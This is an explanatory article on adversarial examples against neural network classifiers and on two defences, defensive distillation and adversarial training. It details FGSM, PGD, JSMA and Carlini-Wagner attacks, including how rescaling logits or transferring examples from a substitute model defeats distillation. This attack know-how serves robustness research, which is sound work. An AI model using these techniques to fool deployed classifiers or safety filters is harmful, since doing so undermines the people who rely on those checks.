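# Adversarial Training and Knowledge Distillation as Defences Against Adversarial Inputs to Neural Networks

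## Adversarial inputs, attackers and distillation: the basics

Adversarial training and knowledge distillation are ways of training a neural network that researchers have proposed as defences against adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. Adversarial training puts such inputs into the training data. Distillation trains a network on another network's output probabilities; engineers first used it to make models smaller, and only later as a defence. Most of the research deals with image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons for this: anyone can see whether two pictures look alike, and image classifiers have a simpler structure than models for graphs or audio.

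### Adversarial examples and threat models

The best-known adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, added a faint pattern that changed each colour value by 0.007, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The picture looks unchanged to a person, but GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labels it a gibbon.

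The term is a year older. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined it in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, after altering a set of unrelated pictures so that one classifier labelled every one of them an ostrich. They also compared adversarial changes with random noise on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet a network still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large brought its accuracy to zero, which suggests that the direction of a change matters far more than its size.

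Whether a defence works depends on the attacker, so a claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to change. The attacks discussed here all target trained models and do not include tampering with training data.

An attacker wants either any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) mentions the digits on a cheque, where a forger gains only if the machine reads a larger amount, so an arbitrary misreading is not enough. Targeted attacks are harder to carry out.

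A white-box attacker has full access to the model's parameters. A black-box attacker lacks this access but can typically send inputs to the model and see its outputs, which may be probabilities or only the chosen class. Black-box attacks are more realistic for a commercial service. Researchers still study white-box attacks because these attacks test a system against the worst case, as the US standards institute NIST (2025) explains.

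The last part is the perturbation budget, written ε: the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. A norm is a way of boiling a list of changes down to one number, and three are common:

- The L0 norm counts how many values changed, whatever the amount.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length: square every change, add up the squares and take the root.
- The L∞ norm is the single largest change to any value.

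Different norms can rank the same two changes differently. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Suppose one attacker shifts every pixel by 0.1, and another turns a single pixel from black to white. The overall shift measures 784 in L0, 2.8 in L2 and 0.1 in L∞, while the single-pixel change measures 1 in all three. The overall shift is therefore the larger change by L0 and L2, but the smaller by L∞. An attacker's budget has to specify its norm, and a model that resists one kind of change may not resist the other. Even a one-pixel attack can work in practice. Xu and colleagues report an experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, in which changing one pixel fooled a standard network on 63.5% of the test images.

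The real concern is whether a person would notice or mind the change. These norms are imperfect proxies for that, but they are easy to compute with.

### How an attacker finds the perturbation

Training a network means measuring its error with a loss function L, computing how L would respond to a small change in each parameter, and adjusting the parameters to reduce L. An attacker instead keeps the parameters θ fixed and computes how L would respond to a small change in each pixel of the input x, given the correct label y. The result is the input gradient, ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), which has one number per pixel. If the number is positive, slightly brightening the pixel raises the loss, and if it is negative, slightly darkening the pixel does. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to compute gradients in training, computes the input gradient just as efficiently.

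The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses the gradient once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient for each pixel and discards its magnitude. This suits an L∞ budget because each pixel can move by up to ε independently of the others, so the attacker may as well move every pixel by the full ε. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the desired wrong label and subtracts the term, which lowers the loss for that label.

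Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such a small change can have such a large effect. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If each of n inputs moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average magnitude m, the output shifts by ε·m·n. The shift therefore grows with the number of inputs, even when the change to each one stays the same size. With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.05, the output can shift by about 0.4 for an image of 784 values and by 75 for an image of 150,000 values. They claimed that deep networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness.

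FGSM's success is decent evidence for that. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it caused a simple linear classifier to misclassify 99.9% of the images and a deeper network to misclassify 89.4%, with the deeper network averaging 97.6% confidence in its wrong answers. But a deep network is only roughly linear. The gradient at the original image describes the loss only near that image, so a single long step can overshoot or miss a perturbation that would raise the loss more.

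Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many short steps and looks again after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard strong attack. Its update is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

where α is a step size smaller than ε and Π stands for projection, which returns any point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. In full, the attacker proceeds as follows:

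1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Pull any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the limit, and keep it within the valid range of brightness.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

For example, a pixel might have an original value of 0.50, with a budget of 0.10 and a step size of 0.04. If the random start puts it at 0.47 and the gradient stays positive, it moves to 0.51, 0.55 and 0.59. The next step would take it to 0.63, so the projection sets it to 0.60, where it stays unless the gradient changes sign. This attack needs one gradient computation per round, while FGSM needs one in total.

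### Robust accuracy and transferability

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The attack must be stated because robust accuracy depends on it. For example, Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks and 64% against weaker black-box ones.

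Measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper limit on the true figure, because the attack may have missed adversarial examples near some of the images it failed on. A better attack may find them and lower the number, which is one reason researchers now commonly report results under AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that serves as a shared test.

One can also measure robustness by searching for the smallest perturbation that changes each answer, instead of fixing the budget and counting errors. Xu and colleagues cite such a result for an early MNIST network, where more than 90% of the test images had an adversarial example within an L∞ distance of 0.1.

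Attackers who cannot see a model's parameters can still attack it, because adversarial examples made for one model tend to fool others. This tendency is called transferability. Szegedy and colleagues measured it by making adversarial examples for a network with two hidden layers of 200 units and showing them to a network with layers of 100 units, which got 20.3% of them wrong. Random noise of a larger average size caused no errors in that network. When the examples were made for the smaller network, the larger one got only 6.6% wrong, so transfer is far from guaranteed. More surprisingly, transfer also occurred between networks that had no training images in common.

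A black-box attacker can exploit this by building a substitute. In the usual method, described by Xu and colleagues, the attacker collects a few plausible inputs, labels them using the target model, trains a network on those labels, and adds more inputs until the network imitates the target well. The attacker has full access to this substitute, and so can run FGSM or PGD on it and send the results to the target. Keeping the parameters secret therefore gives only limited protection, which is why Papernot and colleagues assumed an attacker with access to the trained network.

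Defences can share weaknesses too. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) covers purifiers, programs meant to clean an image before it reaches the classifier. The purifiers tested were built quite differently, and each worked well against ordinary PGD, but adversarial examples optimised against one also got past others.

### Softmax, temperature and knowledge distillation

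A classifier's last layer gives each class a score, called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. Dividing the logits by a larger T brings them closer together before the exponential function can exaggerate their differences, so the probabilities even out. For three classes with logits 5, 1 and −2 the results are:

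| Temperature | Logits divided by T | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 5, 1, −2 | 98.11% | 1.80% | 0.09% |
| T = 5 | 1, 0.2, −0.4 | 59.0% | 26.5% | 14.5% |
| T = 20 | 0.25, 0.05, −0.1 | 39.6% | 32.4% | 27.9% |

Raising the temperature T makes the probabilities of the lower-ranked classes easier to see. It doesn't change the order of the classes, so the model's answer stays the same. At T = 1, the model assigns nearly all the probability to class A and very little to B or C. At T = 5, the output clearly shows that B is a good deal more probable than C.

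Knowledge distillation uses those runners-up. Ordinary training uses hard labels, which put 100% on the correct class and nothing on the rest. Distillation instead trains one network, the student, on the probabilities that a trained network, the teacher, assigns to every class. These probabilities, called soft labels, hold more information than hard labels because they show which wrong classes are more plausible than others. In an example from Hinton and his co-authors, a picture of a BMW has a tiny chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far more likely than mistaking it for a carrot.

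Rich Caruana and his collaborators compressed ensembles, groups of models that pool their predictions, into one small model by training it to match the ensemble's logits. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) later generalised this method using temperature in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. According to *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015), the name "knowledge distillation" comes from their work.

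In the basic procedure a large teacher produces soft labels at a high temperature. The smaller student trains at the same temperature to match them, and then goes into service at T = 1. Its loss C is the cross-entropy between the two sets of probabilities, which is smallest when they agree. If the teacher's probabilities are pᵢ, the gradient of that loss with respect to the student's logit zᵢ is (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T. At temperatures well above the size of the logits, the exponentials become almost straight lines. With N classes, and with both sets of logits shifted so that they average zero, the gradient is then approximately

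∂C/∂zᵢ ≈ (zᵢ − vᵢ) / (N·T²)

where vᵢ is the teacher's logit. At high temperature, then, the student simply copies the teacher's logits, and Caruana's method turns out to be a special case. The T² in the denominator has a practical consequence. Hinton and colleagues got better results by adding a second loss on the correct hard labels, and they had to multiply the soft-label loss by T² to keep it from fading away next to the other.

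On MNIST, their large network made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network made 146 with ordinary training, but 74 when trained on the large network's soft labels at T = 20. In another experiment, the student's training set contained no images of the digit 3, so it could learn about 3s only from the probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on pictures of other digits. After one correction to its overall bias against that class, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. Soft labels can therefore pass on much of what a teacher has learned about the classes, though none of these experiments involved attackers.

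### Two defences and where surveys put them

Both defences appeared within two years of the discovery of adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues had tried mixing adversarial examples into the training of a small MNIST network, and its error on ordinary test images fell below 1.2%, against about 1.3% with dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting. But each adversarial example required a lengthy optimisation, which made the idea impractical. FGSM needs only one gradient computation per example, and in 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues used it to generate fresh adversarial examples against the current model throughout training. Adversarial training still works this way, but with stronger attacks. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues restated the aim as a min-max problem, in which the goal is to find the parameters that do best against the worst perturbation within the budget.

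Papernot and colleagues introduced defensive distillation in 2015. They kept the soft labels and high temperature of earlier distillation, but gave the student the same design as its teacher instead of making it smaller. They hoped this would produce a smoother model with smaller input gradients, which would give attacks such as FGSM little gradient to use.

Adversarial training requires the defender to choose an attack and a perturbation budget in advance, then run that attack repeatedly during training. Defensive distillation requires neither an attack nor a budget, so it appeared to need little computation and to work against attacks in general. Without an attack, however, its training doesn't check whether adversarial examples remain.

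Many surveys separate the two defences in this way. Xu and colleagues divide defences into gradient masking, robust optimisation and detection. They class defensive distillation as gradient masking, which makes a model's gradients useless to an attacker but leaves adversarial examples close to the original inputs. They class adversarial training as robust optimisation, which changes how the model learns so that it classifies attacked inputs correctly. However, Xu and colleagues also note that adversarial training with FGSM can itself mask gradients, so whether adversarial training produces real or only apparent robustness depends on the attack used during training.

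Other papers classify these defences differently. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) lists adversarial training and defensive distillation side by side as common "proactive" approaches, meaning that they strengthen the model instead of watching for attacks. *Quantum-Enhanced Adversarial Robustness in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives adversarial training, defensive distillation and gradient masking separate headings. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Powered Networks*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023) write that adversarial training can also be interpreted as gradient masking. That stretches the term, because white-box gradient attacks still reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network to 46%, so its gradients were still useful to an attacker.

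Sorting defences by the reason an attack fails seems the more useful scheme, because it suggests what will happen when the attacker tries something else. It also fits the direction the field has taken. NIST names adversarial training as one of three classes of defence that have proven resilient, and mentions defensive distillation only as a defence that a stronger attack overcame. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) groups practical defences into robust training, detection and purification, and does not list distillation. However, *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (2025), which studies software that manages mobile networks, still treats both distillation and adversarial training as prominent defences. In its tests, adversarial training gave better protection than distillation.

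"Distillation" has several meanings in this literature. Defensive distillation is the 2015 method, whose teacher is not specially trained to resist attacks. Adversarial distillation came later and combines distillation with adversarial training. The student trains on attacked inputs, and its soft labels come from a teacher that is already robust, usually through adversarial training. The failure of defensive distillation is not evidence against adversarial distillation, which trains on attacked inputs from the start. People also use "distillation" for training a copy of somebody else's model on its outputs. *RAPID* (2026) calls this "unauthorized model distillation", and it is a different security problem because it involves stealing a model's abilities.

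## Defensive distillation and why it failed

Defensive distillation at first seemed to protect against adversarial examples with unusually little extra computation. Papernot and colleagues reported that it cut the success rate of a strong targeted attack from about 96% to under 1%. By the summer of 2016, two researchers at Berkeley had shown that the adversarial examples still existed and that the attack had only failed to find them.

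### The procedure

The defender trains the same network design twice:

1. Train a teacher on ordinary hard labels, with the softmax at a temperature T well above 1.
2. Run the teacher on the training images, still at temperature T, and record its probabilities as soft labels.
3. Train a student of the same design on those soft labels, again at temperature T.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and put the student into service.

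The only significant extra computation is the second training run. The finished network has the same structure and speed as an undefended one, which Papernot and colleagues required of a defence. They also wanted a defence to preserve accuracy and to work on inputs close to the training data.

Soft labels were expected to help because hard labels force a network to be overconfident. A teacher might instead give a badly written 7 a 60% chance of being a 7 and a 40% chance of being a 1. A student trained on those probabilities is less likely to overfit its training images, and so may behave more consistently on slightly different images.

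The student's loss is smallest when it reproduces the teacher's probabilities exactly, so a perfectly trained student would behave just like the teacher. Any gain has to come from training that falls short of this ideal. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* acknowledges this difficulty. It also argues from learning theory that soft labels help a network generalise, but says that the argument is not a strict proof.

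### The argument from small gradients

Their main argument was about gradients, and it rests on three premises:

- Attacks follow gradients, and they need large ones. If the output barely responds to any pixel, an attacker has to change many pixels by a lot.
- A high softmax temperature makes the gradients small.
- A network trained at a high temperature keeps its small gradients when the temperature returns to 1.

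For the effect of temperature they derived the network's Jacobian, the table of how strongly each output probability responds to each input value. Write Fᵢ for the probability of class i, Xⱼ for input value j and zᵢ for the logit of class i. Then, with the terms slightly rearranged,

∂Fᵢ/∂Xⱼ = (1/T) · Fᵢ · Σₗ Fₗ · (∂zᵢ/∂Xⱼ − ∂zₗ/∂Xⱼ)

Papernot and colleagues noted the factor 1/T at the front and that the logits are divided by T inside each F. They concluded that if the logits stay fixed, raising T shrinks every entry in the table.

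That is true at very high temperatures but not in general. For the logits 5, 1 and −2 from the earlier softmax table, the same formula gives the rate at which the probability of class A responds to its own logit as F(1 − F)/T, which is 0.019 at T = 1, 0.048 at T = 5, 0.012 at T = 20 and 0.002 at T = 100. The rate rises at first because the probability of class A is so close to 1 at T = 1 that it barely responds to changes in the logits. A moderate temperature lowers that probability, which increases F(1 − F) by more than dividing by T reduces the rate. So for a very confident network, a higher temperature can make the gradients larger, and attackers later used this.

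The premise about returning to T = 1 had the least support. Papernot and colleagues reasoned that changing the temperature doesn't alter the network's weights or the order of the classes, so the low sensitivity must already be encoded in the weights. They presented this as an intuition that matched their experiments, and wrote that "further formal analysis is needed".

Even the claim that attacks need large gradients is doubtful. FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so an entry of 10⁻²⁰ has the same effect as an entry of 1. Small gradients stop such an attack only when they are so small that the computer stores them as zero.

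### The original results

Papernot and colleagues tested the defence with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which Papernot had co-developed. It works in the L0 norm, changing a few pixels by a lot. At each step it uses gradients to find the pixels that would most raise the network's output for the target class and lower it for the others, sets them to an extreme value, and repeats until the network gives the target label. The researchers took 100 test images from each dataset and tried to turn each into all nine wrong classes, making 900 attempts per model. They counted an attempt as a failure and stopped it if it needed to change more than 112 input values, about 14% of an MNIST image, reasoning that people or anomaly detectors would notice a larger change.

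| Training | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| Distilled, T = 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| Distilled, T = 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| Distilled, T = 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| Distilled, T = 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

At T = 100 the attack reached its target in only about four of the 900 attempts on MNIST. Accuracy changed by at most 1.37 points at any temperature. At T = 20 it fell from 99.51% to 99.05% on MNIST and rose from 80.95% to 81.39% on CIFAR-10. Successful attacks also needed larger changes. On MNIST the smallest change that reached a target rose from an average of 1.55% of the pixels to 13.79% at T = 20.

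In the row for T = 1, the student learns from soft labels without a raised temperature, and the attack works about as well as on an undefended network. The protection against JSMA therefore came from the temperature, and the soft labels alone contributed little. The paper also reports a test that replaced the teacher's probabilities with fixed labels, giving every image 0.9 for the correct class and a small constant for the others. JSMA still succeeded 86% of the time. The paper treats this as evidence that the teacher's knowledge of the classes mattered, but the comparison does not separate that knowledge from the effect of temperature.

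Papernot and colleagues also measured the gradients on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Only 8 images had an average gradient below 10⁻⁴⁰ without distillation, compared with 7,908 with distillation at T = 100. They read this as a sign that the student was much smoother around each image. But their software used 32-bit numbers, which begin to lose precision below about 10⁻³⁸ and become zero soon after, so a gradient of 10⁻⁴⁰ is more likely to indicate a problem with the arithmetic than a very smooth function.

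The paper that introduced defensive distillation acknowledged that other attacks, including FGSM, might still work, and called for more tests. But it expressed confidence that the defence would not start an arms race with attackers who knew about it, because existing attacks were already close to optimal against any model and it was unclear how an attacker could use that knowledge.

### What happens when the temperature returns to 1

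During training, the student's softmax divides every logit by T. At T = 100, the network therefore learns logits about 100 times larger than usual so that it can still produce confident probabilities. In step 4 the defender removes the division but keeps the large logits. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, measured the effect on MNIST. The sum of the absolute values of the ten logits averaged 5.8 in an undistilled network and 482 in a network distilled at T = 100.

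Suppose a student gives an image logits of 500, 100 and −200 for classes A, B and C, and A is the correct class. At T = 1, the probability of B is about e⁻⁴⁰⁰, or 10⁻¹⁷⁴, and that of C is smaller still. The smallest positive number a 32-bit floating-point format can hold is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the probabilities as exactly 1, 0 and 0.

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each logit is the class's probability minus its label. Here that is 1 − 1 for class A and 0 − 0 for the other two, so all three are zero. The loss gradient for each pixel is the sum of the logits' derivatives with respect to that pixel, weighted by those three numbers, so it is also zero. FGSM adds ε times the sign of this gradient, which is zero, so it returns the original image. PGD's steps are also zero unless its random start lands where the probabilities are less extreme.

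If the attacker divides the logits by 100 before the softmax, they become 5, 1 and −2, and the probabilities become 98.11%, 1.80% and 0.09%. The three weights become −0.0189, 0.0180 and 0.0009. These are large enough for the attacker to see again which pixel changes would lower the probability of class A and raise that of class B.

Changing the temperature never alters which class comes first, so the division does not move the decision boundary, which is the set of inputs where two classes tie for first place. Suppose a perturbation moves the smaller logits from 5, 1 and −2 to 2.9, 3.1 and −2, so that class B wins. In the student, the same perturbation moves the logits from 500, 100 and −200 to 290, 310 and −200, and class B still wins. The adversarial example is as close to the original input as before, although the large logits make it harder to find.

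A real student is not exactly an undefended network with scaled-up logits, since it trains separately and on different labels. So distillation could still add some robustness in principle, but tiny gradients at T = 1 are not evidence that it does.

Others have since produced the same effect without distillation. Croce and Hein (2020) examined another research group's CIFAR-10 network in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, the paper that introduced AutoAttack. The network's logits were so large that nearly every entry of the input gradient was zero, and PGD hardly worked. When they divided the logits by a constant, PGD found many more adversarial examples.

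Text classification provides an even cleaner test. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) took a trained film-review classifier and changed only its temperature at inference, lowering it to make the model extremely confident. This doesn't change the model's answer to any input, so its accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at 88.96%. Yet its accuracy under TextFooler, an attack that replaces words, rose from 17.82% to 54.35%. Most of this apparent gain disappeared when they corrected the temperature before attacking.

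### Carlini and Wagner's attacks

Carlini and Wagner first asked why JSMA had failed. As published, JSMA uses gradients of the logits, so vanishing softmax gradients should not affect it. But it weighs changes in all logits equally. It may reject a pixel that raises the target class's logit by 10 because the same pixel raises the least likely class's logit by 15, even though that class's probability would still be practically zero. This flaw does little harm in an ordinary network, but it worsens as the logits grow and cripples the attack when they are 100 times larger. Papernot and his co-authors told Carlini and Wagner that their own tests on distilled networks had instead used gradients of the softmax output. That version fails because those gradients have vanished.

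Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack with two small changes. They divided the logits by T before applying the softmax, then used the gradients of the softmax output. They also replaced JSMA's rule for choosing pairs of pixels with a simpler score for single pixels, which is the effect on the target class minus the combined effect on all the others. Since the probabilities always add up to 1, the pixel with the highest score is the one that most increases the target's probability.

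The modified attack reached its target on 96.4% of the images against an MNIST network distilled at T = 100, changing 36.4 pixels on average, or 4.7% of the image. It also worked at the other temperatures from 1 to 100. On an undistilled network, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and needed to change 45 pixels. The distilled network was, if anything, easier to attack, though Carlini and Wagner warned that the comparison was not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

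One repaired attack in one norm still left room for the defence to help elsewhere. A month later the same authors built new attacks for all three common norms. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treated the attack as a search for the smallest perturbation δ that gives the image x a chosen wrong label t. For the L2 norm they minimised

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

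where

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ )

Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit of class i. The inner part of f is the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the target class. It is positive while another class has the highest logit and negative once the target class does. κ sets how far the target's logit must exceed the others before the attack stops increasing its lead. With κ = 0, any lead is enough. The constant c balances keeping the perturbation small against lowering f. Carlini and Wagner used a binary search to look for the smallest c that worked for each image.

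This objective, f, does not use the softmax, so high confidence in the network cannot make its gradient vanish. Carlini and Wagner chose it after comparing seven objectives, the best of which produced perturbations about three times smaller than the worst. Cross-entropy, which earlier work had usually recommended, was the worst. Croce and Hein later noted that f still depends on the scale of the logits, so an extreme enough rescaling could in principle defeat it. AutoAttack therefore includes a loss that divides one difference between logits by another, so that any common factor cancels.

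Gradient descent handles the L0 and L∞ norms badly, so Carlini and Wagner optimised them indirectly. For L0, they ran the L2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixel that had contributed least, until the attack could no longer find an adversarial example. For L∞, they penalised every change above a threshold and repeatedly lowered the threshold by a tenth.

All three attacks succeeded on 100% of the images, with or without distillation. The table therefore compares the average size of the perturbations for a randomly chosen target class.

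| Norm | MNIST, undistilled | MNIST, T = 100 | CIFAR-10, undistilled | CIFAR-10, T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added almost no value. This is fair for MNIST but a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the L2 distance nearly doubled and the L∞ distance rose by about three quarters. Even so, the increased L∞ distance was only 0.023, or about six of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image. Few people would notice a change that small, and it falls far short of the protection claimed for the defence.

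They also tested whether raising the temperature made networks more robust. When they repeated the original experiment with JSMA, the attack's success rate fell quickly as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had reported. With their own L2 attack on MNIST, they found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the temperature and the average distance to an adversarial example. This is probably the most damaging result for the defence, because the distance should have grown with temperature if high temperatures made networks smoother.

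### Attacks that never touch the student's gradients

An attacker can also avoid using the student's gradients by making adversarial examples on another network. Papernot and McDaniel, two of the inventors of defensive distillation, helped to demonstrate this in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which used FGSM to attack MNIST networks distilled at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. FGSM did badly with the distilled network's own gradients but succeeded at every temperature with those of a substitute network. The paper's explanation was that distillation reduces the gradients around the training points, while the undistilled substitute still has the gradients that FGSM needs.

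Carlini and Wagner made a similar point without training a substitute. They split the MNIST training data between two networks and made adversarial examples on one of them, raising κ so that that network misclassified the examples more confidently. When both networks were undefended, the share of examples that also fooled the second network rose steadily to nearly 100% at a κ of about 20. When the second network was distilled at T = 100, the share reached 100% only at κ = 40. Distillation therefore made transfer somewhat harder, but an attacker could compensate by raising κ.

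*EAD* (2017) describes an attack that extends Carlini and Wagner's objective with a penalty on the sum of the absolute changes to the input. The attack succeeded 100% of the time against distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at every temperature tested. When adversarial examples were transferred from an undefended MNIST network to a distilled one, its success rate reached nearly 99% at κ = 50. Carlini and Wagner's attack peaked at nearly 88% in the same test, which is lower than the figure they reported themselves but still far too high for distillation to be a working defence.

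Distillation does hinder black-box attackers who rely on the probabilities the network returns. According to *Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks* (2017), these probabilities are so extreme that the attacker's loss starts at infinity and then settles at a value where the attack has failed. The paper's attack overcomes this by adding random noise to the image at every step, so that the search explores a small region instead of a single point. After many steps, it finds an image that the network no longer assigns to the original class. An attacker with a good substitute model doesn't need to add this noise.

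### FGSM and the replies

Carlini and Wagner expected FGSM to fail against a distilled network at first, because the gradients were almost always zero. They expected it to work once they divided the logits by T, which had fixed other attacks. But FGSM still failed, and they wrote that they were unable to explain why.

Small gradients cannot be the whole reason, because FGSM ignores their size and the division had stopped them from being zero. Such adversarial examples also exist, since FGSM examples from a substitute did fool distilled networks. Perhaps the gradient at the original image points in an unhelpful direction for a single large step, while attacks that take many steps can adjust their direction as they go. This would fit the evidence, but neither pair of authors tested it.

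The defence's inventors also used FGSM in their reply. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016), which appeared in July 2016, the same month as the first break, tested the attack on all 10,000 MNIST test images with ε = 0.3. FGSM succeeded on 88.03% of them against an undistilled network, and on fewer than 1.5% against a network distilled at T = 100. Carlini and Wagner accepted that FGSM failed, but the reply did not test their modified JSMA, and the August attacks soon showed that it had established little. On a distilled MNIST network, those attacks needed an average L∞ change of only 0.18, or 0.25 for the hardest target class. A budget of 0.3 would usually have been more than enough, so FGSM had failed to find adversarial examples that existed within that budget.

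*Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016), which Papernot and McDaniel wrote with two colleagues, states that transfer attacks can evade any defence that masks gradients without correcting the model's wrong predictions. In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), the two conceded that attackers could now evade the original method and proposed a replacement.

The new version keeps the two training runs but drops the high temperature, and T stays at 1 throughout. It also replaces the teacher's soft labels with a measure of the teacher's uncertainty. The defender runs each training image through the teacher about 20 times, randomly switching off some of its neurons each time, and measures how much the logits vary. This variation is σ(x). The student has one extra class, for outliers, and its label for each image is

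- correct class: 1 − α · σ(x)/σₘₐₓ
- outlier class: α · σ(x)/σₘₐₓ

where σₘₐₓ is the largest variation over the training images and α sets how much the uncertainty counts. With α = 0.9, an image with half the maximum variation has a label of 55% for its correct class and 45% for "outlier". Papernot and McDaniel hoped that the student would then either recover the right class of an attacked image or reject it as an outlier. An extra term in the loss was meant to deal with very small perturbations.

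This version did better against a wider range of attacks. On MNIST, the student classified correctly or rejected a large share of the FGSM-style and JSMA examples whose L2 size was below 4. An optimisation attack of the kind introduced by Carlini and Wagner still succeeded at some settings. Transfer attacks did about as well as direct ones, which suggests that the student's robustness did not come simply from hidden gradients. Accuracy fell from 98.41% to 97.28%, which means roughly 70% more errors on ordinary digits. The evaluation, which the paper describes as preliminary, covered only MNIST and existing attacks. The result is therefore promising at best, and it offers little support for the original method, because this version dropped both the high temperature and the teacher's class probabilities.

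Surveys still mention defensive distillation, usually with a warning. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls it insufficient on its own and recommends combining it with adversarial training and methods that detect attacks.

### High temperature without a teacher

The temperature effect has also reappeared under the name temperature scaling. Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, trained networks on hard labels at temperatures up to 100 and ran them at T = 1, which is defensive distillation without the teacher. On CIFAR-10, a network trained at T = 1 had 0% robust accuracy under PGD with an L∞ budget of 8/255. A network trained at T = 100 had 94.29% robust accuracy and 95.05% clean accuracy.

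Those figures are suspicious because they mean that PGD achieved practically nothing. Xuan and colleagues argued that the attack was fair because they ran it at T = 1, so nothing weakened its gradients. But training at a high temperature and attacking at T = 1 is exactly the combination that made the gradients vanish in 2016. They did not report what happens when the attacker divides the logits by 100, but their other results suggest that accuracy would fall. Under an attack based on Carlini and Wagner's loss, the same network's accuracy was only 37.32%, and they concede that high temperatures give no robustness against targeted attacks.

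That 37.32% is still better than the 19.19% of the network trained at T = 1, so training at a high temperature may help. Raina and colleagues also reported a real gain from it in text classifiers, and their claim carries more weight because they had just shown how temperature can create a false gain. But a modest gain is far from the near-immunity of the original results.

### What the method assumes

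Papernot and colleagues assumed a strong attacker with access to the trained network, but their defence works only if the attacker takes gradients through the softmax at T = 1 or uses another attack that large logits disrupt. It fails if the attacker rescales the logits, chooses a loss that avoids the softmax, or transfers adversarial examples from another model. An attacker who can see the parameters can also see that the logits are very large and use either of the first two methods. One who cannot see them can train a substitute model and use the third.

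The method also requires a network that computes probabilities from scores that can be divided by a temperature, as a softmax classifier does. Papernot and colleagues said that extending it beyond classification would require a replacement for those probabilities. They also assumed that the student would keep its low sensitivity at T = 1. That would require its logits to stay about the same size whatever the training temperature, but nothing in the training keeps them small.

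Whether the gradient vanishes also depends on the number format. In the example with logits of 500, 100 and −200, 32-bit floating point rounds the probability of class B to zero. A 64-bit format can store 10⁻¹⁷⁴, which would be enough to give FGSM and PGD a direction again, because they use only the sign of the gradient.

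## Adversarial training: objective, algorithm and evidence

Adversarial training tries to eliminate adversarial examples, whereas defensive distillation only made them harder to find. The defender attacks the network throughout training and trains it to give the correct outputs for the altered inputs.

### From FGSM examples to a min-max objective

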